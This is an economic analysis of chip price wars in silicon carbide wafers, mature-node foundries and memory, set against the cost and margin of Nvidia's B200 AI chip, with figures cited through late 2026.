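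Running a factory at 25% of capacity greatly raises the cost of each wafer. Depreciation makes up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. SMIC runs its factories almost full. If it ran them at 25%, depreciation per wafer would nearly quadruple and the total cost per wafer would more than double. Wolfspeed's cost structure is different, but it had the same kind of problem when Chinese suppliers were halving their prices.

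### Why silicon carbide followed solar

All five conditions from the solar industry were present, though some were stronger than others.

Access to equipment mattered most. American export controls do not cover most of the machines used for silicon carbide, and China now makes much of its own equipment. An executive at a Taiwanese equipment maker told KrASIA that Chinese firms "don't need the likes of Applied Materials" for this kind of semiconductor. The methods were also well known, since companies such as Wolfspeed had been selling the wafers for years, so Chinese firms had to become good at an existing process rather than invent one.

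State support was large. China's national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has committed 688 billion yuan (about $96 billion) to the chip industry as a whole since 2014. SICC reported 128 million yuan of "government grants and others" in 2025, twice the 2024 amount and equal to 8.7% of its revenue. The OECD's total for solar manufacturers was 3.2%, though that covers twenty years, while SICC's figure is for a single bad year. SICC also raised about 2 billion yuan by selling shares in 2025, ten times its loss for the year, which allowed it to keep operating at a loss.

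The surplus also reached foreign customers. SICC made 47% of its sales outside mainland China in 2025, and it supplies more than half of the world's ten largest makers of power devices.

Wafer buyers could switch suppliers, but less easily than people who buy solar panels. Customers in the car and solar industries take six to twelve months to test a new supplier's wafers, according to SemiMedia, and some hesitated because they feared the supplier would go bankrupt before the tests ended. SICC tells investors that high switching costs protect established suppliers, but it took customers from Wolfspeed within a few years, which weakens that argument. Politics can also interfere. The Japanese company Toshiba broke off a partnership with SICC, reportedly over economic security and the risk of losing technology and staff.

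Companies disagree about why prices fell. In 2024 SICC attributed the fall to better technology and larger scale. Doris Hsu, who chairs the Taiwanese wafer maker GlobalWafers, blamed new factories around the world and slower sales of electric cars. TrendForce's *Global SiC Substrate Revenue Declines 9% in 2024* (2025) partly supports Hsu's explanation. It reports that weak demand from carmakers and industry slowed the growth in shipments, and that revenue fell to $1.04 billion.

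Weak demand helps explain the timing and the damage to Wolfspeed. It can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese suppliers were charging about 40% less than foreign ones in the same weak market, and SICC then sold 75% more wafers at half the price. TechInsights' *Commoditization Hits the SiC Industry* (2025) gives a sensible combined explanation, in which cheap Chinese wafers turned the product into a commodity, and slow car sales, excess capacity and Wolfspeed's high costs made the result worse.

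### Silicon carbide prices in 2026

The price war had not clearly ended by late 2026. In June, *How China's subsidized SiC boom is driving global prices to the floor* (Huang, 2026), a report in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES, described Chinese suppliers still cutting prices on very thin margins. In July, *Six-inch SiC substrate price rebounds as supply tightens* (Huang, 2026), by the same reporter, said six-inch prices had reached the bottom and were starting to recover. In September, *SiC substrate capacity expansion continued* (Chen, 2026) forecast the rebound for 2027. A small recovery in some contracts would fit all three reports.

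SICC's accounts also suggest that the worst has passed. It sold wafers at a loss in the last quarter of 2025, but its gross margin recovered to 19% in the first quarter of 2026. Guosen's analysts still expect its average price to fall to about 1,450 yuan in 2026 and 1,110 by 2028, mainly because eight-inch wafers will keep getting cheaper. Huang (2026) reports in *China's 8-inch SiC suppliers turn to pricing discipline after 6-inch price war* that the leading Chinese suppliers of eight-inch wafers are now choosing customers more carefully and protecting their margins. Solar manufacturers have tried for years to agree on similar restraint and failed, but silicon carbide has fewer serious competitors, and SICC alone has half the eight-inch market.

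AI data centres are also changing demand because they need more efficient power supplies. Wolfspeed's revenue from these data centres doubled over three quarters, according to DQIndia's *Wafer capacity set to surge*. Yole Group cautions that AI is still a smaller market for silicon carbide than cars and industry.

### China's share of mature-node chips

Mature-node chips, usually made at 28 nanometres or above, run car electronics, household appliances and phone screens, and they manage the power supply in almost every electronic device. Foundries charge customers per processed wafer, so prices are usually quoted per wafer. Foundries use eight-inch and twelve-inch wafers, and the older processes mostly use eight-inch ones.

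Three forecasters agree that China's share of the world's mature-node capacity is growing, but their figures differ. The research firm IDC expected the share to be about 28% by 2025, and the industry association SEMI thought it could reach 39% by 2027. These two forecasts are often quoted together, but an increase of 11 points in two years would be very fast, and they may not count the same factories. TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) reports that TrendForce had already put the share at 29% in 2023 and expected only 33% by 2027.

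Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights gives a much higher estimate, that China could meet almost all the world's demand for these chips, but the other figures do not support it. He says the world's mature-node factories are running at well below 80% of capacity. At 80%, a country with 28% of the capacity could meet about 35% of demand, and one with 39% could meet about 49%. Utilisation would have to be far lower for a country with 28% of capacity to meet all the world's demand.

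China's chip industry has grown quickly. SMIC's revenue passed $8 billion in 2024, more than double the 2018 figure, and its yearly investment rose from $1.8 billion to over $7 billion. Many newcomers had no background in chips. The appliance maker Gree and the food delivery company Meituan, for example, bought stakes in small chipmakers supported by city governments, much as unlikely newcomers had entered solar to compete with JA Solar. Beijing also exempted eligible chipmakers from corporate income tax for ten years.

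### The slump of 2024

Average chip prices in China fell by more than 10% in 2024, according to TechInsights. Hutcheson writes of "price collapses", and the prices of some chips may have fallen much further, but the average price did not come close to halving. TechInsights also found that average prices outside China rose by over 50%, though expensive AI chips and memory probably caused much of that rise.

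Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, shipped more wafers in the third quarter of 2024 than a year earlier, but its revenue fell by 7.4% because it sold them for less, according to The Standard's *SMIC net jumps 58pc on record revenue*. Its gross margin dropped to 12.2%. In early 2025, Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told investors to expect more competition later that year as new factories opened, and said the price "will not go up".

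Chinese firms could cut prices on older-generation chips for much the same reasons as in silicon carbide. They could buy most of the machines, and the processes were more than ten years old. Customers could also switch suppliers, though a new chip design takes nearly a year to go from completion to volume production. The head of a chip-testing company told KrASIA that foreign chipmakers selling in China were also turning to Chinese foundries, which charged less than the chipmakers would spend making the chips themselves.

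TechInsights names Tower, SkyWater and GlobalFoundries as the Western foundries most exposed to Chinese competition, and finds that even TSMC faced lower prices at 28 nanometres and above. The American chipmaker onsemi cut 9% of its staff, although Tom's Hardware doubts that China was the only reason. No large foundry failed as Wolfspeed did. Mature-node chips come in thousands of designs and are sold to many industries, so a weak market for cars or phones does not cut orders at every factory at once.

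### The American tariff decision

In December 2024 the Biden administration opened an investigation into Chinese mature-node chips and silicon carbide wafers under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets the government punish unfair foreign trade practices. The Trump administration finished it a year later. The US Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025) found that China's conduct was unreasonable and harmed American commerce. It lists more than 100 Chinese plans for the chip industry over 25 years and gives China's last published goals as an 80% share of its home market and a 56% share of the international one.

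The penalty was a new tariff, initially set at 0%. It will rise on 23 June 2027 to a rate that USTR must announce at least 30 days earlier. Sheppard Mullin's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* interprets the delay as a way for President Trump to adjust the rate when the trade truce with China expires. Chinese chips are already subject to a 50% tariff from an earlier case, and the new one will be added to it.

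Neither tariff is likely to stop a Chinese surplus from affecting world prices. The new duty applies to chips, wafers and very pure silicon, which is also the raw material of solar panels, but not to a Chinese chip inside an imported washing machine. When the investigation began, American officials admitted that they did not know how many products sold in the United States contained Chinese chips. The tariffs also miss most of the industry's sales. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC earned 90.8% of its revenue in China and only 7.8% in the United States (Ma 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

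### Why mature-node prices rose in 2026

Foundries raised their prices for eight-inch wafers by 5% to 15% in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026). They then raised prices for some twelve-inch mature processes by 5% to 10%. Chinese companies led the increases. Nexchip, China's third-largest foundry, announced a 10% rise from June, after SMIC and Hua Hong had raised their prices, according to TrendForce's *China’s No.3 Foundry Nexchip to Hike Prices 10% from June* (2026).

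SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and its gross margin rose to 29.9% from 22.0% a year earlier. Its average revenue per wafer rose about 11%, though 凤凰网 warns that part of the increase came from selling more expensive kinds of wafer. Hua Hong ran at nearly 103% of its rated capacity in the second quarter, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026).

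AI caused much of the change, because a server full of AI chips also needs many older ones, especially to manage its power. TSMC and Samsung made the shortage worse by closing eight-inch capacity from the second half of 2025 to concentrate on more profitable work, and some of their customers moved to Chinese foundries. Average eight-inch utilisation at the world's ten largest foundries rose from about 80% in 2025 to nearly 90%, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026). Materials also became more expensive.

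Galen Zeng, an analyst at IDC, warned of oversupply in early 2025. In March 2026, Zeng (2026) wrote that mature nodes were "finally leaving behind the era of price competition". Chinese firms kept building in between, and accounted for nearly 70% of the new twelve-inch mature capacity that TrendForce counted in 2026. Prices rose anyway because demand grew faster and competitors withdrew. State support and new factories are therefore not enough to bring prices down while the AI boom keeps those factories full.

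The new capacity will still be there if demand weakens. Higher memory prices are already hurting sales of phones and other consumer electronics, and many foundry customers are trying to postpone the increases planned for late 2026. Zhao expects a severe shortage of chipmaking capacity in 2027 that will last until the middle or second half of 2028. SMIC benefits when customers believe this and order early, but TrendForce also expects prices to keep rising through 2027. Roy Chun Lee, a trade economist in Taipei, told a forum in November that China would keep adding excess industrial capacity and exporting the surplus (Chuang, 2026, *China's tech self-sufficiency drive keeps overcapacity in place*).

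## What an Nvidia AI chip costs to make and why it sells for more

Chinese suppliers of solar panels and silicon carbide wafers cut prices until many were losing money. Nvidia still keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after paying for production. Its prices could fall far even without any improvement in manufacturing, if buyers had other suppliers to choose from.

### What goes into a B200

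The B200 is a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives a likely range of $5,700 to $7,300 for the production cost and compares it with a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000.

| Part of the B200 | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
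| Good parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power parts, circuit board, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

Nvidia does not publish these costs, so Epoch AI estimated them from analysts' reports and suppliers' accounts. Its estimate for the logic dies uses a price of $17,000 for a processed wafer from TSMC. A B200 needs two dies of about 800 square millimetres each, and roughly 62 fit on a wafer. In its central estimate, Epoch AI assumes that 60% of them work, which leaves about 37 good dies at $460 each, or a little over $900 for the pair. At a yield of 40%, the lowest Epoch AI considers, the pair would cost about $1,400. The logic dies are the hardest part for China to make without EUV machines, but they account for only a seventh of Nvidia's cost.

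The memory is a simpler sum. The B200 carries 192 gigabytes of HBM, and at $15 a gigabyte that comes to $2,880.

Epoch AI had no reliable price for packaging, so it calculated a cost per chip from TSMC's revenue. It estimated how much of that revenue comes from CoWoS, the process TSMC uses to package AI chips, then took Nvidia's share and divided it by the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips it expected Nvidia to ship. Nvidia's share of the revenue is uncertain because its packages are larger and more complex than most, and probably cost more.

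A package that fails its final test wastes about $3,800 of dies and memory. If 80% of packages work, the middle of Epoch AI's range for yield, the packager must start 1.25 packages for every good one, wasting about $950 of parts per good package. Epoch AI puts this loss at $420 to $1,700. Yields improved during 2025, according to its data on chip components, so the loss may now be near the bottom of that range.

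At a price of $35,000, a B200 that costs $6,400 to make has a gross margin of 82%. Nvidia's overall gross margin is lower, partly because it sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks, and the other equipment in them probably has lower margins.

Epoch AI also leaves out research, software and sales. Nvidia reported operating expenses, which cover all three, of $9.2 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or 8% of revenue. If these expenses were 8% of the price of every product, they would add about $2,800 to the cost of a $35,000 chip, bringing its full cost to about $9,200. That is over 40% more than the cost of making it but only about a quarter of the price. A smaller company with a similar research budget would have to spread it over fewer chips.

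### Memory's growing share of the cost

Memory made up 52% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on parts for their AI chips in the first quarter of 2024, and 63% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, while that of logic dies stayed at 13% to 14%. The four companies' total spending on parts rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

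These shares are uncertain, and memory's could have fallen from 62% to 54% if Epoch AI's estimates for all the parts were wrong in the direction least favourable to a rise. A rise is much more likely, because designers were putting more memory in each chip. The H100 had 80 gigabytes, the B200 has 192 and the newer B300 has 288. At $15 a gigabyte, the B300's memory would cost $4,320.

Then memory became more expensive, as AI companies ordered more than manufacturers could produce. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, its finance chief Colette Kress told investors that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and were "headed even higher into next year". Nvidia forecast that its gross margin would fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, then be 72% to 73% over the following year, once its own price increases took effect. The companies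 that build servers for Microsoft, Google, Oracle and other big customers had already told them about those increases. Servers shipped from early 2027 would cost over 15% more in many cases, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

Nvidia has not said what this did to the cost of a single chip, but Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate. If HBM doubled in price, the B200's memory would cost $2,900 more, and the memory lost in failed packages would add another $700. The cost of making the chip would rise by more than half, to about $10,000, and the gross margin at a price of $35,000 would fall from 82% to 71%.

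Nvidia's forecasts suggest that it could absorb higher memory costs but has decided not to, although Bloomberg's reporters see the price rises as a sign that even Nvidia cannot absorb them. A system that sells for $100 at a 75% margin costs $25 and earns $75. If the price rises to $115 and the margin slips to 72.5%, the system costs about $32 and earns $83, so less than half of the extra $15 covers higher costs. This calculation is approximate because it assumes that Nvidia receives the whole increase and keeps selling the same mix of products. A company with strong competitors could not easily raise its profit on each system while its costs were rising.

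### How far the price could fall

The middle of the B200's reported price range, $35,000, is $28,600 more than the chip costs to make. The table shows how the price would change if one thing changed at a time and customers received the whole saving.

| Change | New price | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Free logic dies | $34,100 | 2.6% |
| Memory at half price | $33,550 | 4.1% |
| Every part at half price | $31,800 | 9% |
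| Gross margin of 50% | $12,800 | 63% |
| Gross margin of 20% | $8,000 | 77% |

The prices in the last two rows are the making cost divided by its share of the price. At a 20% margin, for example, the $6,400 making cost is 80% of the price, so the price is $8,000. The first two rows ignore the parts wasted in failed packages. With those included, free logic dies would save 3.2% and half-price memory 5.2%.

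Nvidia might instead keep its percentage margin and lower the price in proportion to its costs. The price would then fall by 14% if logic dies were free and by 23% if memory cost half as much, though most of each cut would come out of Nvidia's profit. Halving the cost of every part would only halve the price. A price collapse would therefore have to come mostly from a lower margin.

A 20% margin would be very low for an AI chip, but SICC, the silicon carbide supplier, earned only about half that in 2025. Nvidia could not fund its present research on a 20% margin. At $8,000, each chip would bring in $1,600 more than it cost to make, but Nvidia's operating expenses are $2,800 a chip. It would need to charge about $9,200 a chip to break even, 74% below the current price.

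A rival could undercut Nvidia even with much higher costs. Suppose a Chinese company could make a chip as good as the B200 for $12,800, twice what Nvidia spends. At a 20% margin, it would charge $16,000, less than half of Nvidia's price. A solar manufacturer with costs that far above its competitors' would have gone out of business. Poor yields are therefore a smaller obstacle to a low price in AI chips than in solar, but they limit how many chips a company can make. A rival that can supply only a few buyers does not force Nvidia to change its price for the rest.

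### What keeps the margin high

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter ending in October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Its AI chips were developed from graphics chips for PC games that sold for hundreds of dollars.

The most immediate reason for the high margin is that Nvidia cannot make enough chips. In August, customers' forecasts implied that its revenue would double in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, but Nvidia predicted growth of only 70% because its suppliers could not deliver more. In November it raised that forecast to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). On those figures, about an eighth of the demand would go unmet. Buyers who fear a shortage often ask for more than they need, so the real gap may be smaller. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least the end of that fiscal year.

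Nvidia also finances some of this demand. It has invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs and guarantees some data centre companies a minimum income on part of their capacity. It expects labs that rely on its financial support to provide about a quarter of its business in the year to January 2028. Kress acknowledged that some people would call this circular financing, but argued the risk is limited because Nvidia could move the chips to other customers. That works as long as other customers are short of chips, but in a slump the labs' chips would come back on the market just as prices were falling. Those labs' expected share of Nvidia's business is also larger than the unmet demand, so losing them could turn the shortage into a surplus.

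Nvidia reserves much of the memory and packaging capacity that its competitors need. It took 69% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, up from 46% in 2024, and about 58% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI's component data. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the HBM and the packaging but only about 12% of the most advanced logic production. Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the main limits on the number of AI chips in 2025. A new competitor would have trouble getting either, even with a good design and a foundry ready to make it.

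By October 2026 Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is about 13 times the production cost of everything it sold that quarter. These commitments keep parts away from rivals while demand is strong. If demand fell, Nvidia would still have to buy parts for chips it could not sell at current prices, which would give it a strong reason to cut prices.

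Software matters most to customers outside the largest cloud companies. Developers have written programs for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software since 2007, and moving to another chip means rewriting or at least retesting them. Companies such as Google can afford to write software for their own chips, but smaller cloud companies, governments and ordinary businesses mostly can't. Those customers provided $47.5 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data centre revenue in the October quarter. An Nvidia chip can also run almost any AI model, so its owner can rent it to someone else if the first customer leaves. Nvidia argues that this makes lenders more willing to finance its chips. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers share AI models.

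Nvidia releases new designs before competitors have caught up with its old ones. It began shipping Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in August 2026. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first full quarter. A company that matched the B200 today would be competing with a product that Nvidia is already replacing. Nvidia's high margin funds the research behind this pace.

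The shortage is the most temporary of these reasons for Nvidia's high prices. When it ends, Nvidia will still be able to charge more than its rivals because of its software and newer designs, but probably not four or five times what the chip costs to make.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Google and Amazon can avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin by designing their own AI chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. They still pay for manufacturing and for help with the design. Epoch AI estimates from its component data that Amazon shipped 210,000 Trainium2 chips in the first quarter of 2025 and 335,000 in the last, or nearly 1.1 million for the year. Its estimate for Google is 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with a range of 261,000 to 628,000.

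Google's main partner on these chips is the American company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom would earn about $5.5 billion from TPUs in roughly the same months, or about $12,000 a chip. The two estimates do not cover exactly the same period, and Google may pay for some parts separately. TPUs also differ from the B200 in power and memory, so the gap between this figure and Nvidia's $35,000 is not the saving on the same amount of computing. Still, the gap shows that a large customer can get a capable AI chip for far less than Nvidia charges.

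None of this has lowered Nvidia's margin so far. Google and Amazon make their chips mainly for their own data centres, so most other buyers cannot easily switch to them. Both also need HBM and TSMC's packaging, and Patel argues that Nvidia reserved TSMC's capacity early and left Google short of it. Amazon also still buys from Nvidia, which announced in August that Amazon's cloud business would install another 2 million Nvidia chips by the middle of 2028. Fortune reports that the big companies' ability to do without Nvidia depends partly on how much memory they can get, so their own chips are likely to put more pressure on Nvidia's prices once memory is easier to buy.

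### How fast computing already gets cheaper

The price of computing normally falls every year, so a large fall does not by itself show that a collapse has begun. Patel described a fall of between a third and three-fifths with each two-year generation, or 18% to 39% a year. In the middle of that range, the price halves every two years, or falls 29% a year.

The table applies those rates for three years to the price of the computing power in a $35,000 B200. A collapse means a price well under half of what the trend would give, so the last two rows show the smallest price drops that would count as one.

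| | Slow trend | Middle | Fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall on trend | 18% | 29% | 39% |
| Price after three years on trend | $19,100 | $12,400 | $8,000 |
| Half the trend price | $9,500 | $6,200 | $4,000 |
| Yearly fall needed to reach it | 35% | 44% | 51% |

In the middle case, the price would have to drop below $6,200, which is less than a B200 costs to make. A price war over chips like the B200 that took three years to arrive would not be enough unless parts became cheaper or a government covered the losses. Chinese designers would also have to keep improving their chips.

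The trend is rough because Patel was describing an argument about rental prices, not reporting measurements. Nvidia claims a far bigger improvement, saying that Vera Rubin produces AI output at one thirty-fifth of the cost of the last Blackwell systems. But manufacturers choose comparisons that favour their new products, so this figure is a poor guide to the average job.

Newer chips are not cheaper to make. Epoch AI puts the cost of an H200, an H100 with more memory, at $3,480, a little over half the cost of the newer B200. Computing becomes cheaper because each new chip does much more work, whereas solar panels became cheaper partly because each panel cost less to make.

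In 2026 the trend stopped for buyers who needed chips quickly. An H100 that rented for about $2 an hour in 2024 cost some AI labs as much as $2.40, the highest price Patel had seen. Such contracts cover only a small part of the market. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has more than 98% of its capacity on contracts longer than three years, so it can't raise most of its prices. Nvidia's price increases for early 2027 will also make some existing Blackwell systems more expensive than they were in 2026.

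If newer chips became plentiful in 2027, Patel's trend would value an H100 at $0.70 an hour. That would be 71% below $2.40 and could easily look like a collapse, but the fall would only return the H100 to the price it would have reached without the shortage.

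## Memory chips and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Memory accounts for about half the cost of making an AI chip, and of all the chip's parts, its market most resembles that of solar panels. The dies in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones, PCs and servers. Manufacturers build DRAM to shared standards, so customers can replace one brand with another, and several gluts have lowered prices and forced weaker companies out of business. China has a large DRAM maker, CXMT. But memory prices rose steeply in 2025 and 2026, and a lack of HBM limits how many AI chips Chinese companies can make.

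### Learning, gluts and dumping

A DRAM cell stores one bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. Smaller cells put more bits on each wafer, which made memory rapidly cheaper for decades. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) estimates that the number of bits in a given area grew about 100-fold per decade when the industry was advancing fastest, but has only doubled in the past ten years. The capacitors are now so narrow that each holds just tens of thousands of electrons, and shrinking them further makes the charge harder to read.

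In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that seven generations of DRAM sold between 1974 and 1992 had an average learning rate of 20%, about the same as for solar panels. A company learned three times as much from each additional chip it made as from each one a rival made, and it learned as much from foreign rivals' output as from domestic rivals'. Little of what it learned on one generation of chips carried over to the next.

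Irwin and Klenow also found that Japanese companies learned no faster than others, although they had taken most of the market in the 1980s. They probably gained their advantage by continuing to invest when others stopped. When demand fell in 1985, Japanese factories kept producing and prices fell by well over half. Most American manufacturers stopped making memory chips, including Intel, which had started as a memory company. The American government accused Japan of dumping, or selling abroad below cost or below the home price. In 1986 Japan agreed to minimum prices, much as Chinese solar exporters later did with the European Union.

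The next boom came in 1993, when PCs running Windows needed about four times as much memory as older ones. Manufacturers announced about 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996, and prices fell by more than 60%, according to Patel and colleagues. Gluts like this last because a memory factory costs so much to build that its owner keeps it open as long as the price covers the running costs. About 20 companies made significant amounts of DRAM in the mid-1990s, and three or four do now. The most recent glut was in early 2023, when the industry had 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* (2025).

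### How CXMT grew

The city government of Hefei, which also subsidised solar manufacturers, started CXMT in 2016 with Zhu Yiming, a chip entrepreneur. City funds provided 14.4 billion of the company's first 18 billion yuan in funding, according to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), an analysis by SemiAnalysis. The funds kept investing for nearly ten years while the company lost money. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025 but still had accumulated losses of about 36.7 billion yuan (about $5 billion).

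CXMT built on technology developed by other companies. It licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in the 2009 downturn, and its managers have said they obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. It also hired engineers from Qimonda, American chip companies, South Korea and Taiwan. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

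By late 2024 CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, Fujian Jinhua, were selling DDR4, an older type of DRAM, at a 50% discount. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins producing DDR5 memory* reports that their new chips cost less than second-hand ones and that the large manufacturers responded by making less DDR4. CXMT achieved some of that discount by selling at a loss. Its gross margin was −113% in 2023, when it spent $2.13 on production for every dollar of sales, and −4.7% in 2024.

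The newer DDR5 memory was harder to make. TrendForce cited reports that CXMT's yield had risen from 50% to 80%, but Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025* put the yield just above 50% in mid-2025. CXMT still expanded, from 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 at the end of 2025, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. Wang and colleagues put the 2025 figure at 265,000. In September 2026 CXMT announced that its next process was in mass production. *CXMT says its G5 memory platform has entered mass production* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that this process fits at least 50% more dies on each wafer.

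### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron dominate the DRAM market. They lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, Patel says in his interview. AI models then began to work through longer texts and longer chains of reasoning, which takes much more memory. Prices took about a year to respond, and a new factory takes two years to build, so Patel expects little relief until late 2027 or 2028. Growing demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes the shortage worse because HBM uses three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory.

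CXMT's average price rose by 63% in the third quarter of 2025, 68% in the fourth and 57% in the first quarter of 2026, more than quadrupling in nine months. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $7.3 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025, although it shipped only 11% more memory than in the previous quarter.

CXMT had halved the price of DDR4 a little over a year earlier, but it now charged only 5% to 10% less than its foreign rivals. A trader in Shenzhen's electronics market said that some CXMT products cost more than Samsung's, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT still spends over 30% more than its rivals to make each bit of DDR5. Its profits therefore come from the shortage rather than from low production costs.

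Wang and colleagues put CXMT's gross margin at over 70% in early 2026, so its prices could fall by about 70% before it was selling below cost. Its average price would have to fall by 77% just to return to its mid-2025 level. As with H100 rents, most of a fall that size would only reverse the increase caused by the shortage.

### Could Chinese factories end the shortage?

Jason Chen, the chairman of the Taiwanese PC maker Acer, thinks memory prices will fall soon. "How could it stay short forever?" he asked reporters in September 2026, pointing to the Chinese factories coming into production. *Tech Exec Says China Is About to Burst the Memory Chip Pricing* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Chen expects prices to rise more slowly in early 2027, peak around the middle of the year and then fall. Chen also accused SK Hynix of forecasting a shortage until 2030 as a signal to its competitors to keep prices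 high. Acer, HP, Asus and Lenovo are already designing products that use CXMT's memory.

Chen said the shortage had already disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast of further price rises. He also runs a company that buys memory, so he would benefit if sellers believed him.

Wang and colleagues had argued the opposite in June. They think fears that Chinese DRAM will flood the market are overdone for at least two years, and expect supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by more than 10% in 2027. They argue that CXMT earns too much from high prices to want to end them, and could not build factories much faster if it tried. In their forecast, CXMT adds capacity for 235,000 wafers a month between 2026 and 2028, while Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together add 620,000. CXMT's share of the new capacity falls from 45% in 2026 to 20% in 2028, so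 the established companies would be more responsible for any glut in 2028.

Weaker demand could bring forward a fall in memory prices. By July 2026 prices were rising more slowly because buyers of PCs and phones could not afford much more, according to TrendForce figures in China Daily's *Chinese memory chip stocks surge* (2026). Patel expects worldwide phone sales to drop from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. If AI companies also cut their orders, Chen's date would look reasonable. Otherwise, he is probably right that prices will fall, as they have after every earlier memory boom, but wrong to expect it so soon.

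CXMT made only 3% of its 2025 sales outside China and Hong Kong. Industry executives quoted in KrASIA's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch* expect the new Chinese factories to serve mainly local customers. The new supply would still affect world prices, because memory that Chinese phone makers no longer buy from Samsung is available to other buyers.

### How HBM is made

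Ordinary DRAM cannot supply data fast enough for most AI work, and would leave the logic dies idle most of the time. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, has 2,048 data connections and delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second. DDR5 connected along the same length of the chip's edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, by Patel's estimate, or 20 to 40 times less.

Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe how manufacturers build a stack:

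1. They make a wafer of DRAM dies with space between the memory cells for vertical connections.
2. They etch deep holes into the silicon and fill them with metal. These through-silicon vias carry power and data up the stack.
3. They attach the wafer to a carrier for support, grind down the back until the vias show, and add tiny solder bumps to both sides.
4. They cut out the dies and stack 8 or 12 of them on a base die, which connects the stack to the processor. Each layer must line up to within a few thousandths of a millimetre.
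5. They bond the layers. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, while Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer in turn.

The vias take up space that could have held memory. SK Hynix's DDR4 stores 85% more bits per square millimetre than HBM3 made with the same generation of process, so HBM needs nearly twice the area to store the same number of bits, even before yield losses. Lower yields account for much of the remaining difference.

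Stacking losses compound with each layer. If each bond works 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks will work (0.99^8) and 89% of twelve-layer ones. At 95% per bond, the figures are 66% and 54%. Real stacks do worse than this formula predicts because small misalignments that are harmless in one layer add up over twelve. Even before stacking, the dies fail more often than ordinary DRAM dies.

The wafer-area penalty for HBM is larger at CXMT. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of its HBM3 dies work and that 70% of those survive stacking and packaging, for a total yield of about 25%. If its ordinary DRAM yields 80%, CXMT needs roughly six times as much wafer area per bit for HBM as for ordinary memory.

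### China's stockpile and the grey market

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American export controls on it took full effect at the end of December 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline, according to SemiAnalysis. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. SemiAnalysis expected a shortage by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei started 2026 with enough HBM for another 280,000 chips and would run out during the year.

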